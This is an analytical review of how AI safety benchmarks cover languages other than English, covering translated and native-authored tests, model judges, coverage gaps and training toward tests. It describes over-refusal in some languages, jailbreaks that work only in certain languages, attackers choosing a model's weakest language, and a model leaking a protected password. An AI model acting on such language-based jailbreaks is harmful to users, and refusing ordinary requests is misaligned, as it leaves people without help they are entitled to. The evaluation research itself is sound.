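Much of the evidence on how safely models behave in different languages comes from translated tests. MultiJail, for example, consists of 315 English requests and their translations into nine other languages. Translating a test is cheap and gives every language nominally the same questions. But a model can look safer or more dangerous in a language than it really is if a request's meaning changes in translation or if answers in that language are harder to score.

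*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation exercise that Singapore's AI Safety Institute led in the months up to February 2025. The partners started with 699 prompts from three existing tests, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. They translated all or some of the prompts into nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and both a model judge and human annotators scored the answers.

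The annotators accepted 85.1 percent of one model's answers on average and 73.7 percent of the other's. Acceptance rates were slightly lower in most other languages than in English. Both models are now old, and the partners cared more about the method than about the scores.

### Choosing the English items

A translated test has the same gaps as the original harm taxonomy. Some of its items may also no longer be valid in a new country. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One item concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a model that supplied the poem would have broken no law. Mustafa and Wu describe a larger loss in SafetyBench, a test in Chinese and English. Its makers dropped the whole category of sensitive topics because Chinese and English answers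 to political questions differed systematically.

Translation also keeps the format of the original test suite. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which newer models mostly resisted single harmful requests in low-resource languages but gave harmful answers in roughly 42 to 71 percent of longer conversations. A suite of single requests translated from English would miss that weakness in every language.

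### Errors in translation

The translation of one word can change what an item tests. An English prompt in the Singapore-led exercise asked a model to forge handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, a neutral word for copying. Another prompt asked for "Hello" in Spanish. The Malay version spelled it "Helo", and the model refused because that isn't an English word. Translation software can also refuse or alter unsafe text. When translating SafetyBench, ChatGPT refused some items and toned down or changed others, so the SafetyBench team switched to Baidu Translate.

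Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, measured how often translation goes wrong and tried to repair it. Their benchmark has 45,000 items in 12 languages, some collected from native sources such as online forums and some adapted from English tests. They adapted the English items in four steps:

1. Google Translate or a language model writes a first version.
2. A language model lists the errors and rates how well the item still tests the same harm, given local names, currency and customs.
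3. If the rating is too low, a language model rewrites the item.
4. Human annotators review and correct the result.

In a random sample of 500 items, 71 percent of a language model's Bengali translations and 36 percent of its Malay translations had errors before repair. After all four steps, the figures were 12 percent and 3 percent. The improvement includes the annotators' corrections, so it doesn't show how well the automatic steps would work alone.

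Errors on this scale could badly distort a safety score. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 percent of correctly translated requests and to none of the mistranslated ones. The measured rates before and after the repair would be

0.20 × (1 − 0.71) = 5.8 percent

0.20 × (1 − 0.12) = 17.6 percent

The actual distortion is probably smaller, because many errors would leave a request recognisably harmful. Correcting the errors could also bias scores in the opposite direction. Ning and colleagues allowed annotators to make an item more harmful than the English original but never less, which might make models look worse outside English.

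Researchers disagree about how much translation quality matters. The 2026 study that Onuoha and colleagues cite found that it was the main reason for the remaining differences between languages, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it explained very little of why some requests were harder than others in a particular language. Both results could be right. If all the Swahili translations were slightly poor, Zhang and colleagues' formula would count the effect as part of Swahili's general difficulty, not as the extra difficulty of any one request.

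### Checking the translations

Few benchmark makers can afford to have native speakers check every item, so some use software. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) did this for *UbuntuGuard*, which tests whether safety filters can tell when a chatbot has broken a policy. They started from questions that 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written for a Google project. GPT-5 turned the English questions into policies, two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke them, and Google Translate put everything into 11 African languages.

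A language model then scored the translations out of 100. Four volunteers each read 20 items in Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba or Hausa and found that the meaning became unreliable below a score of about 70. Abdullahi and colleagues kept a test item only if both its policy and its conversation scored above this threshold. The table shows the effect on six of the languages.

| Language | Average policy score | Test items before check | Test items kept |
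|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 93.3 | 435 | 435 |
| Zulu | 82.9 | 344 | 318 |
| Hausa | 66.4 | 468 | 278 |
| Nyanja | 48.6 | 144 | 39 |
| Igbo | 42.6 | 388 | 98 |
| Tumbuka | 0.0 | 261 | 0 |

The check improved the test's quality but left the fewest items in languages that software translates badly, and none in Tumbuka. The Tumbuka translations may have been useless, or the scoring model may have been unable to process the language, and none of the four volunteers was assigned to it. The Hausa average of 66.4, which Onuoha and colleagues criticised, dates from before the check, so it understates the quality of the remaining Hausa test items. Abdullahi and colleagues did not score the much larger set of training items.

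### Answers in the wrong language

Even a perfectly translated prompt may not get an answer in the language tested. In the Singapore-led exercise, one model answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42 percent of the time. One model answered more than 75 percent of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu safety score mostly measures English answers, which many Telugu speakers could not read.

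Other answers were harmless only because they made no sense. When a Telugu prompt asked whether a man in Yokohama was a certain girl's father, a model produced a barely readable account of his career as a film star. A French prompt hid a question about the first crewed Moon landing in a simple code, and the model passed because it decoded the question wrongly. Scoring comprehension separately would keep such answers from counting as evidence of good safeguards.

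### Model judges and human annotators

The model judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu, 10.6 percent in Mandarin, 8.9 percent in Farsi, 8.3 percent in French and 6.7 percent in Korean. They disagreed on no more than 5 percent in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili. Japanese has far more digital text than Swahili, so you can't predict a judge's reliability in a language from how much digital text the language has.

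Some of the disagreements were about whether an answer counted as a refusal, which matters less than whether it was harmful. The French team found that judge and annotators agreed on acceptability 97 percent of the time and disagreed more often about refusals. The Japanese team gave separate figures for 400 answers from each model, on prompts that didn't include jailbreaks:

| | One model | The other model |
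|---|---|---|
| Answers that annotators found unacceptable | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Answers that the judge found unacceptable | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Unacceptable answers that the judge missed | 40 | 19 |
| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |

The judge never flagged an answer that the annotators accepted, and it ranked the two models correctly. But it missed about half of one model's unacceptable answers and nearly two-thirds of the other's. Agreement was still high because most answers were acceptable. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed with the annotators on 80 percent of one model's answers and 93 percent of the other's.

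The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. In a French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it couldn't reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012". The judge ruled that the model had kept the secret, even though the reply contained the password.

Human annotators are an imperfect standard too. The four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes one of them changed their mind on a second reading. A single native speaker did all the Telugu annotation. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them agree with the judge more often. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of the differences between English and other languages to the answers themselves, so up to a fifth may come from annotators having different standards.

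A single agreement figure for many languages can hide poor agreement in one of them. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark in 12 South Asian languages, reports a kappa of about 0.64 between GPT-4o's judgements and those of bilingual reviewers. If kappa were 0.69 in 11 languages and 0.09 in the twelfth, the average would still be 0.64. Using several judges can help identify doubtful labels. The next joint exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two judges and had annotators record more about the quality of each answer.

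### Tests built around local harms

People who join a project to check translations have limited influence over what it tests. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Kenya's institute annotated the Swahili answers and wrote the Swahili analysis, but it did not choose the models or define the measures. The institutes discussed the harm categories together, though Singapore built the tools that applied them.

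Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *IndoSafety*, started with harms that matter in Indonesia. They added seven categories to an existing English taxonomy:

- ethnic groups and cultural practices
- disputed history
- Indonesian people and institutions
- misuse of Pancasila, the state philosophy
- regional separatism
- religion
- the supernatural

They wrote 321 prompts by hand and expanded them with a language model, which left 1,042 after human checks. They used a less capable model for this because GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 refused to write such sensitive material.

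Local categories can include contested political judgments. A model fails IndoSafety if it advocates separatism, for example by arguing for Papuan independence. Many Indonesians would agree with that rule, but a supporter of independence could reasonably call it censorship. The makers of a local benchmark therefore have to decide whose standards to use, just as the makers of an English benchmark do.

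Azmi and colleagues translated 1,472 of IndoSafety's 2,514 prompts from English tests and edited them to suit Indonesia, for instance by changing the name DeShawn to Slamet. Such changes make a prompt more natural but can also change what it tests. DeShawn suggests to American readers that a man is Black, whereas Slamet is a common name among the Javanese, Indonesia's largest ethnic group. A prompt written to test for racial bias could therefore stop testing for it once the name is changed.

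IndoSafety's best-known finding also depends on translation. Azmi and colleagues produced versions of 500 formal Indonesian prompts in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, and native speakers corrected them. Mustafa and Wu report that models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers substantially more often in the other four. Because the requests were the same, the difference must come mainly from how they were expressed. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) found something similar in Bengali, where writing style affected the rate of unsafe answers more than the choice of language did.

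UbuntuGuard's results are also better evidence about language than about culture. Of the 15 models and filters tested, 14 had lower F1 scores in African languages than in English. DeepSeek-3.1, for example, fell from 98.4 to 80.6 percent. The English version describes the same African situations, and all seven general-purpose models scored above 94 percent on it, so the situations themselves caused few errors. However, the models had a written policy to follow, and they might do worse if they had to know the local norms themselves.

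### A harder test or a more Chinese one?

Mustafa and Wu argue that culturally grounded tests find failures that other tests miss. Their example is FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark that includes values from Chinese philosophy such as harmony and benevolence. They report that ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 53 percent of FLAMES prompts, compared with 1.6 percent in Safety-prompts and 3.1 percent in CValues, two earlier Chinese tests.

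But the makers of FLAMES also designed its prompts to trick models, while the other two tests use simpler ones. A trickier test would get more unsafe answers even without any Chinese philosophy. Much of FLAMES also covers familiar subjects. Of the 1,000 prompts *Flames* (2023) describes, 429 concern safety and 75 concern data protection, compared with 201 on morality. Since all three tests are in Chinese, the comparison also can't show that native-authored items work better than translated ones. Testing that would take two sets of equally tricky prompts, one with the cultural content and one without.

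Ning and colleagues cite more direct evidence that translation loses something, a finding from *PolygloToxicityPrompts* that models produce more toxic output in response to text people wrote in their own language than to translated text. Some subjects also have no English original to translate. Thirty Bengali speakers wrote the 3,000 items of BengaliMoralBench, which include questions about good manners during power cuts and about the difference between zakat, the alms that Islam requires, and voluntary charity.

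### Weaknesses of native-authored tests

A native speaker's knowledge is still local, which is a weakness of AraSafe because its contributors are mostly Egyptian. AfriHate has fewer than 200 examples of hate speech in some of its languages, too few for a precise score. Native speakers can also disagree about what is harmful. Onuoha and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.13 for the Kenyan part of XtremeSpeech, a collection that relied on local fact-checkers.

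The selection process can also filter out local harms. Ning and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 and another safety filter to find harmful native text for LinguaSafe. Any harm these filters missed would have been less likely to enter the benchmark. Descriptions of datasets can also be unreliable. Onuoha and colleagues found two datasets that appeared native-authored from other descriptions, although their own papers explain that the items were machine-translated from English.

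### The case for translation

Translation costs much less than writing a new test. Professionals were paid $19 to $54 an hour to adapt the prompts in RTP-LX. At ten minutes per prompt, adapting a set the size of MultiJail would take about 53 hours and cost roughly $1,000 to $2,800 per language. AfriHate, by contrast, depended on a large collaboration and outside funding. For a language that has no safety test, a carefully checked translation is much better than nothing.

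Translation also lets testers compare answers to the same request. The Korean team in the Singapore-led exercise found 127 jailbreak prompts that worked in only one of the two languages, 98 in Korean and 29 in English. Two unrelated sets of prompts could not show this, because one set might be harder. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) used 15,000 matching prompts in each of five languages and found that Llama 3.2 was particularly unsafe on tax crime in Italian, a weakness that an overall score would hide.

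LinguaSafe loses some of this comparability by mixing native and translated items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had a vulnerability score of 14.0 in English, 7.0 in Arabic, 5.9 in Thai and 28.3 in Hungarian, where lower is safer. Differences between the items could explain part of that spread. Half of the score also comes from multiple-choice questions that ask which requests are unsafe, so a model can improve its score by treating every request as unsafe. Claude's over-refusal in Arabic and Thai fits this explanation. Ning and colleagues suggest that Claude over-refused because its training included too few borderline examples in those languages.

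Translation is easiest to justify for harms that are the same everywhere. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in any language, and a tester mainly needs to know whether a model will give them to someone who asks in Zulu. The translated request must be technically accurate, but it doesn't need to reflect Zulu culture.

### Choosing a method

A translated test can show whether a model treats the same request differently in another language, as long as speakers of that language check the items and a sample of the scores. It can't show how often the model fails on what people ask in that language, or whether the English test left out a harm that matters to them. A test written by native speakers can show both for the people and subjects it covers, but its scores are hard to compare with those from another language.

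When a model does badly on a native-authored test, translating the test into English can help explain why. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 30 percent of a set of Bengali prompts. If it fails on only 5 percent of the English versions, its main problem is probably with Bengali, and more safety training in that language might help. If it also fails on 30 percent in English, the subject or trickiness of the prompts is a more likely cause.

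## Where does the comparison with citation databases hold, and where does it fail?

The case for treating gaps in citation databases and gaps in AI evaluation suites as one problem has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each covers only a sample, whether of journals, languages, kinds of work or harms.
2. Language, convenience and earlier prominence determine what gets into the sample.
3. Readers take a blank for a low value, meaning little research or little danger.
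4. Databases and suites therefore mislead people most about what they cover least.

No published work seems to make this argument about both citation databases and AI safety evaluation suites. Thelwall (2026), in *Large language models and responsible research evaluation*, comes close in subject. Thelwall finds that the Leiden Manifesto's principles for using research metrics responsibly all still apply when language models score journal articles. But that paper is about using AI to evaluate research, whereas safety benchmarks are used to evaluate AI.

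*Whose fairness?* (2026) counts publications on AI bias, using Scopus and other mostly English-language sources. It concedes that it can't fully separate regional gaps in the research from gaps in the databases. For example, a Nigerian study of bias in Hausa chatbots could be missing from a count of AI research if Scopus omits the journal. The two kinds of coverage bias can add up in this way without being alike.

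Separate studies support each premise, but combining the premises into one argument is an inference. Most of the differences between citation databases and AI safety evaluation suites are also inferred.

### Coverage and selection

Covering only a sample does no harm in itself. Pollsters can learn a lot about a country from a thousand people if they choose them fairly. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of more than 7,000 languages, and Web of Science covered 22 percent of active journals in 2014. If Web of Science had picked those journals at random, history and chemistry would each have been missing about the same proportion of their journals.

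Selection is far from random in both citation databases and AI safety evaluation suites. About 96 percent of Web of Science documents are in English, and safety researchers have studied English almost ten times as often as Chinese. Convenience also affects what gets included, since journals are easier to index than books and programming tasks are easier to mark than management decisions. Wang and colleagues inferred the role of convenience from the pattern of tasks, so the evidence about benchmark makers' motives is weaker than the evidence about databases, which publish their entry rules.

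A journal must already have citations to enter the main Web of Science indexes, and one company applies that rule. By contrast, no one controls which benchmarks are published, so UbuntuGuard and IndoSafety could appear without anyone's permission. But their creators can't make a large developer run the tests and report the results, which is the closest a benchmark comes to being indexed. Hudson found that few models had results on existing specialist tests of finance and regulation.

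### Do readers mistake a blank for a low value?

The evidence that readers make this mistake is weaker than the evidence about selection. With citation databases, the rules often require the mistake. A university that counts only indexed publications gives an unindexed book no credit, even if the promotion committee has read and admired it.

For AI, the evidence that people assume an untested danger is absent is indirect. The developers of the filter DuoGuard list far more languages than they tested, which could lead people to make this mistake but doesn't show that anyone did. In Emmerson and colleagues' survey, only 10 of 21 people were confident that they knew what the safety scores did not represent. The other 11 were at least aware that they might be missing something, which is different from making this mistake.

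A direct experiment would give each buyer one of two reports on the same model, one with a poor Swahili score and one that left Swahili out, and ask how safe the model is for Swahili speakers. Nobody seems to have run this experiment. Rules could also produce the mistake even if nobody believes it, as they do in universities. The EU's AI Act requires standardised evaluation of the most powerful models, and if the standard protocols left out a language, a company could comply without testing its model in that language.

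### Undercounts and unknowns

The conclusion holds well for simple citation counts, because a missing citation can only lower a scholar's total. The less Web of Science covers, the larger the undercount. At Melbourne, for example, it missed a larger share of humanities scholars' citations than of social scientists'. Averages are less predictable, because leaving out little-cited papers can raise them.

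A missing safety test, by contrast, produces no score. If a reader relies on the score from another language instead, the size of the error depends on how much the model's results differ between the two languages. If a model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of requests in English and 10 percent in Hausa, the English figure understates the Hausa rate tenfold. If the Hausa rate is also 1 percent, the English figure happens to be accurate. For Grok, which did worse in English than in Bengali, the English figure would have overstated the danger in Bengali.

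The conclusion therefore needs to be weaker for AI. People know least about a model's behaviour where evaluation suites cover it least, but their guesses are not necessarily most inaccurate there.

### Who has a reason to complain?

A gap in a citation database makes a field look weak, whereas a gap in a safety suite can make a model look safe, and this difference probably affects how soon anyone fills the gap. A historian knows when her articles are missing and has a career reason to say so, and her publisher can apply for inclusion in the database. A developer benefits from a clean safety record, at least for a while, and the people at risk may never learn that the tests left out their language.

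Developers still face some pressure, because outside researchers can make their names by finding failures and a public scandal may cost a company more than a test would have. Nobody has compared how long gaps last in citation databases and in safety suites, so the claim that safety gaps meet less resistance rests only on an argument about incentives.

Capability benchmarks are more like citation databases, because gaps in coverage can hide real strengths. A law firm that finds no tests of legal work may underestimate a model, just as a ministry may underestimate its historians if a database omits their work. Dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, are the exception. If nobody tests for one, people may wrongly assume that the model lacks it and think the model is safer than it is.

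### Adding papers and writing tests

Clarivate could add 32 million publications to its platform in one year because the papers already existed and OpenAlex had catalogued them. Copying a catalogue is quick, but it can go wrong, as Zheng and colleagues found with OpenAlex's patchy Chinese records.

People have to write or translate a safety test for each new language. AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts per language, according to MLCommons. At ten minutes per prompt, adapting that many would take 4,000 hours and cost between $76,000 and $216,000 at the hourly rates professionals received for adapting RTP-LX. The testers would then have to run every model on the new prompts and check that the judge works in that language.

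Expanding a citation database or an evaluation suite can create a false trend. *Web of Science Core Collection's coverage expansion* (2023) warns that growth in a country's or field's research output may come from growth in the database. Similarly, a developer's newer model could look more dangerous than its last one just because the suite had added a harder category. An analyst can correct a publication trend by counting the same journals in every year. A tester can likewise compare the two models on the old items, but can run the new items on the old model only if that model is still available.

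The comparison also fails because a test question loses much of its value once models have seen the answer, whereas a database can count an article from 1995 forever. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, partly for this reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem statement. The problems come from public code that many developers use for training, so the exposure could have been accidental.

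OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. After a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

### Counting harms

Ulrich's directory has many errors, but people can find and correct them, as Mongeon and Paul-Hus did with journals it wrongly listed as inactive. Usable lists of languages and occupations also exist, so an evaluation suite's coverage of these can be measured in much the same way as a database's coverage of journals.

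There is no natural unit for counting harms. Bad medical advice could count as one harm, or as separate harms for wrong doses, missed emergencies and false cures. Suppose a taxonomy lists ten harms and a suite tests five of them, so its coverage is 50 percent. If someone splits one of the tested harms into six, coverage rises to 10 of 15, or 67 percent, even though no questions were added.

Long lists such as the MIT AI Risk Repository can still reveal gaps, and so can news reports, as Allaham and colleagues showed. But these sources can't show that a suite is complete. Even a suite that covered 100% of the Repository's entries might miss a harm that nobody had written down.

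### What an English score reveals about Hindi

A language missing from a safety evaluation suite is a less serious gap than a field missing from a citation database, provided that safety training carries over between languages. The same model answers in English and in Hindi, so its English results are some evidence of how it will behave in Hindi. A university's physicists and historians are different people doing different work, so citations to the physicists provide no information about the historians.

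In *CREST* (2025), a content filter trained only on Hindi did nearly as well in Assamese as one trained on Assamese (F1 scores of 83.9 and 84.7 percent), and slightly better in Sindhi than one trained on Sindhi (86.1 and 85.6 percent). These three languages are related, and *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports that safety training carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Hausa has no close relative among the high-resource languages, so it may benefit less from training in other languages.

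Two studies from August 2026 examined the internal workings of models and reached different conclusions. *Who Bridges Safety?* identified parts of a model that help it refuse harmful requests in both high-resource and other languages. Disabling those parts reduced safety in the other languages much more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen parts did. Strengthening them with extra training made the model safer, even in languages left out of that training. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found that requests in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the way models represent harm in English, whether the requests were literal translations or adapted to the local culture.

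Both findings could be right, because models could share some machinery between languages without using it reliably in all of them. The evidence for shared machinery is stronger in one respect, because researchers intervened in the model and measured the effect, whereas the evidence for a weak connection is a correlation. But *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports that safety often deteriorates when it transfers to low-resource languages. Most of the studies it covers attribute this to the shortage of text in those languages during the model's initial training.

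If they are right, English results are least informative about the languages with the least text, which also have the fewest tests. Evidence of transfer has a coverage bias too, because researchers can measure transfer only to languages that have a test. And we can learn little from an English score about a harm that hardly arises in English, such as a false rumour about a Kenyan election, however well the model understands Swahili.

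### The weakest language and the worst harm

An attacker can choose the language in which a model is weakest. Suppose a model answers safely 99 percent of the time in 19 languages and 60 percent of the time in a twentieth. Its average across all 20 is about 97 percent, but an attacker who uses the twentieth language gets a harmful answer to 40 percent of requests. If the evaluation suite left that language out, both the average and the worst-case score would be 99 percent.

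For misuse, a good average over many languages is the wrong goal, and even the worst-case score covers only the languages tested. Citation databases have no real equivalent of this problem. A university may advertise the ranking in which it does best, but that doesn't expose anyone to an attack.

The two cases also differ in how much severity matters. Proportional representation, the standard that Maddi and colleagues applied to regions, is a sensible test of fairness for journals. But if one request in a million concerned chemical weapons, a suite of 12,000 prompts that matched the proportions of users' requests would most likely contain none on the subject, even though a single useful answer could contribute to many deaths.

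A safety suite can therefore have a good reason for uneven coverage. Clarivate also justifies its selection by importance, but it judges importance mainly by citations, which depend partly on what the database already includes. Testers can judge that a nerve agent is worse than an offensive joke without counting anything. They will find it much harder to agree on how many tests discrimination deserves compared with fraud, so severity justifies some gaps more clearly than others.

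### Training towards the test

Authors have good reasons to move towards indexed journals, but there is only weak evidence that indexing rules changed what they write. Developers have a similar reason to train models on whatever benchmarks measure. Wang and colleagues call benchmarks "a primary driver of agent development", but they didn't measure this effect.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that the danger is built into the technology. It relies on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Deep learning adjusts a program to improve some measure, so a measure is always the target. But that measure doesn't have to be a public benchmark, so the argument alone doesn't establish that developers train towards benchmarks.

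The best evidence that they do comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They tested 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and compared models trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report practices such as including question-and-answer material in the first stage of training. To make a fair comparison between large and small models, the researchers fitted the formula

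A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, r is the accuracy expected from guessing, and α is the benefit of more computing power. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

They then trained every model further on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and about 600,000 mathematics problems, and measured the lead again. Separately, they compared some of the older models with and without this extra training.

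| Difference in accuracy, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer models' lead after all had the same practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models' gain from practice alone | 8.6 | 22.3 |

The newer models' lead practically disappeared, which suggests that most of it came from more practice at this kind of task. Models trained with more computing power still scored higher afterwards, so the practice had not erased every difference between models. The newer models had also learned a format more than a set of answers. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no significant lead until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style.

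Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard this kind of training as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. The models they studied date from 2024 or earlier, and both benchmarks measure capability. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) adds that conditions on Chatbot Arena may lead companies to tune models to that site, but it also doesn't directly address safety.

Evidence about safety tests is more limited and mixed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that safety filters did worse on newly written prompts than on public ones. The new prompts also differed in kind, so the result suggests but does not prove that the filters were trained on public tests. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* (aithos) found that several older models behaved least safely on widely published prompts and close variations of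 them, so exposure to a safety test may sometimes lower a model's score.

Developers and testers take the problem seriously enough to hide test questions. MLCommons keeps half of AILuminate's prompts private. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial that Google began in August 2026, in which outside evaluators test a Gemini model inside an encrypted environment. This setup hides the prompts from Google and the model's inner workings from the evaluators.

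According to *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), keeping test questions private solves only part of the problem. It stops a model from training on them directly, but the model may still have read the documents the questions came from, learned the outcome of an event the test asks it to predict, or practised many questions with the same pattern. An agent may also find the answers during the test, for instance by searching the web. A model that had practised on AILuminate's public prompts could therefore do better on the private ones without becoming safer in general.

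Some training towards safety tests is welcome, though. If a new Hausa test led developers to train models to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, Hausa speakers would benefit. By contrast, when a Norwegian historian switches to English to get into an index, Norwegian readers lose scholarship in their own language. Adding a language to a safety suite could improve models as well as measure them, but no study seems to have compared models' safety in a language before and after a major suite added it.

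### Cryptography and drug trials

Gaikwad makes a different comparison, to two fields where sound tests missed serious failures. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged security systems mainly by their mathematics. Then, in 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, mistakes in use and criminals exploiting human procedures. Researchers from outside the field later found ways to recover a secret key by timing a device or measuring its electric current.

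The medical examples concern people left out of testing. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so doctors learned about doses and side effects mainly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices failed to detect dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

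Gaikwad makes three claims about AI on the basis of this pattern. A list of harms reflects the people who wrote it. Tests built from the list rarely reveal harms outside it. And automated testing can't fix this, because a program that searches the list more thoroughly has no way to notice what is missing. Gaikwad also names three findings that would count against the argument:

- An automated attacker restricted to an English-centred list finds harms specific to non-Western settings as often as local evaluators do.
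- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and countries.
- Incident reporting shows no bias by language or access, and developers respond to harms in other languages as quickly as to harms in English.

Nobody seems to have compared an automated attacker with local evaluators. Gaikwad offers a small experiment in six languages as a first test of whether the missed harms are spread randomly. But its requests were translated from HarmBench, so every harm in it was already on an English list. The experiment could therefore test whether a model's behaviour changes with language, but not whether the list is missing any harms. Zhang and colleagues found that some models did worse in English. That pattern isn't random either, but it doesn't fit the prediction that failures are concentrated outside English.

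The evidence on incident reporting favours Gaikwad's view, since the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language news. It doesn't establish how quickly developers respond, because they also receive private complaints in many languages from users and rarely publish those complaints.

Drug trials are a better parallel than citation databases for the danger of leaving a language untested. A gap in either kind of testing can make a product look safe, and the people left out are the ones harmed. Results also partly carry over to the untested group, because men's and women's bodies have much in common, as do a model's answers in English and Hindi. Cryptography is the better parallel for attackers and for harms missing from every list.

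Citation databases are a more useful comparison than drug trials for understanding how gaps in coverage arise and last. Their coverage can be measured, their entry rules favour what is already prominent, and authors adjust to the index. A model may similarly change when its developer sees which tests matter, whereas a drug doesn't change because a trial measured it.

Two cases cast doubt on Gaikwad's claim that the remedy always came from outside the original community. Web of Science's own editors expanded its regional coverage, and the FDA reversed its own rule on women in trials. Insiders can evidently fill a gap once they know about it and have a reason to act, though knowledge alone may not be enough. Researchers documented the pulse oximeter's errors on darker skin in 2005, but a study fifteen years later found that these errors still put Black patients at greater risk.

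## How should an evaluation suite choose and report its coverage?

Researchers who study citation counts have spent more than a decade trying to limit the harm that coverage bias does in universities. Their proposals can guide builders of AI evaluation suites, although there is little evidence that the proposals changed how universities judge people.

### Four attempts to reform research assessment

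The Leiden Manifesto, which Hicks, Wouters and their colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, sets out ten principles for using research metrics. The third is to protect excellence in locally relevant research, partly by building metrics on good literature in languages other than English. In the manifesto's example, Spanish sociologists with many citations in Web of Science had worked on abstract models or American data, while high-impact papers in Spanish dealt with subjects such as local labour law and family care for the elderly. Different people may have written the two kinds of paper, so the example doesn't prove that anyone gave up local subjects to please foreign editors. But an evaluator who looked only at Web of Science would reward the first set of subjects and overlook the second.

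The Leiden Manifesto won a European prize in 2016, according to Georgia Tech's *Two Years After Publication, Leiden Manifesto Shows Wide Influence* (2017), and its website reports that the University of Glasgow adopted a matching policy in 2019. Neither the prize nor the policy shows that sociologists who study Spanish labour law now find it easier to get promoted.

Finnish and Norwegian organisations and a European research network launched the Helsinki Initiative in 2019. Its signatories want universities and funders to reward researchers for reaching the public, protect non-profit national publishers, and value good work whatever its language. They say evaluators who use metrics should "adequately" take into account journals and books in all languages. They don't define "adequately", but Web of Science and Scopus alone would surely fall short. Kulczycki and Pölönen (2024), in *Helsinki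 Initiative 5 years*, looked at 94,000 peer-reviewed social science and humanities articles that researchers in seven European countries had published in their local languages, and report that the two databases covered only 3 to 8 percent of them. An evaluator would need another source, such as a national publication database.

By April 2024 the initiative had 1,043 signatories from 76 countries, and the Council of the European Union had welcomed it. Kulczycki and Pölönen, who help promote the initiative, offer only signatures and endorsements as evidence of its success. They don't compare how evaluators treated Polish or Finnish articles before and after.

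Signatories of the 2022 Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment commit to recognising valuable contributions regardless of language. CoARA, the coalition behind the agreement, has a working group on language bias in metrics, expert judgement and rankings. According to DORA (2024), a campaign for better research assessment, the group aims to give institutions guidelines and tools. The agreement also favours expert judgement over counting, which may create a different language problem. Some funders now ask for a narrative CV, in which applicants describe their achievements in prose, and Kulczycki and Pölönen point out that this can disadvantage people writing in a second language.

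The 2024 Barcelona Declaration on Open Research Information commits its signatories to making openness the norm for the records about research that they use and produce. It sets no target for languages, but open records make gaps easier to find. Céspedes and colleagues were able to identify millions of mislabelled articles in OpenAlex because anyone can download its data. The declaration's effect is hard to isolate, partly because some changes were announced before it. The Sorbonne, for example, had said several months earlier that it would drop Web of Science.

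All four documents are voluntary, and Türkiye went in the opposite direction when it decided to monitor its universities with Scopus from 2026. The builders of an AI evaluation suite can publish what their own suite leaves out, whereas these reformers have to persuade thousands of universities to act.

### Naming the languages

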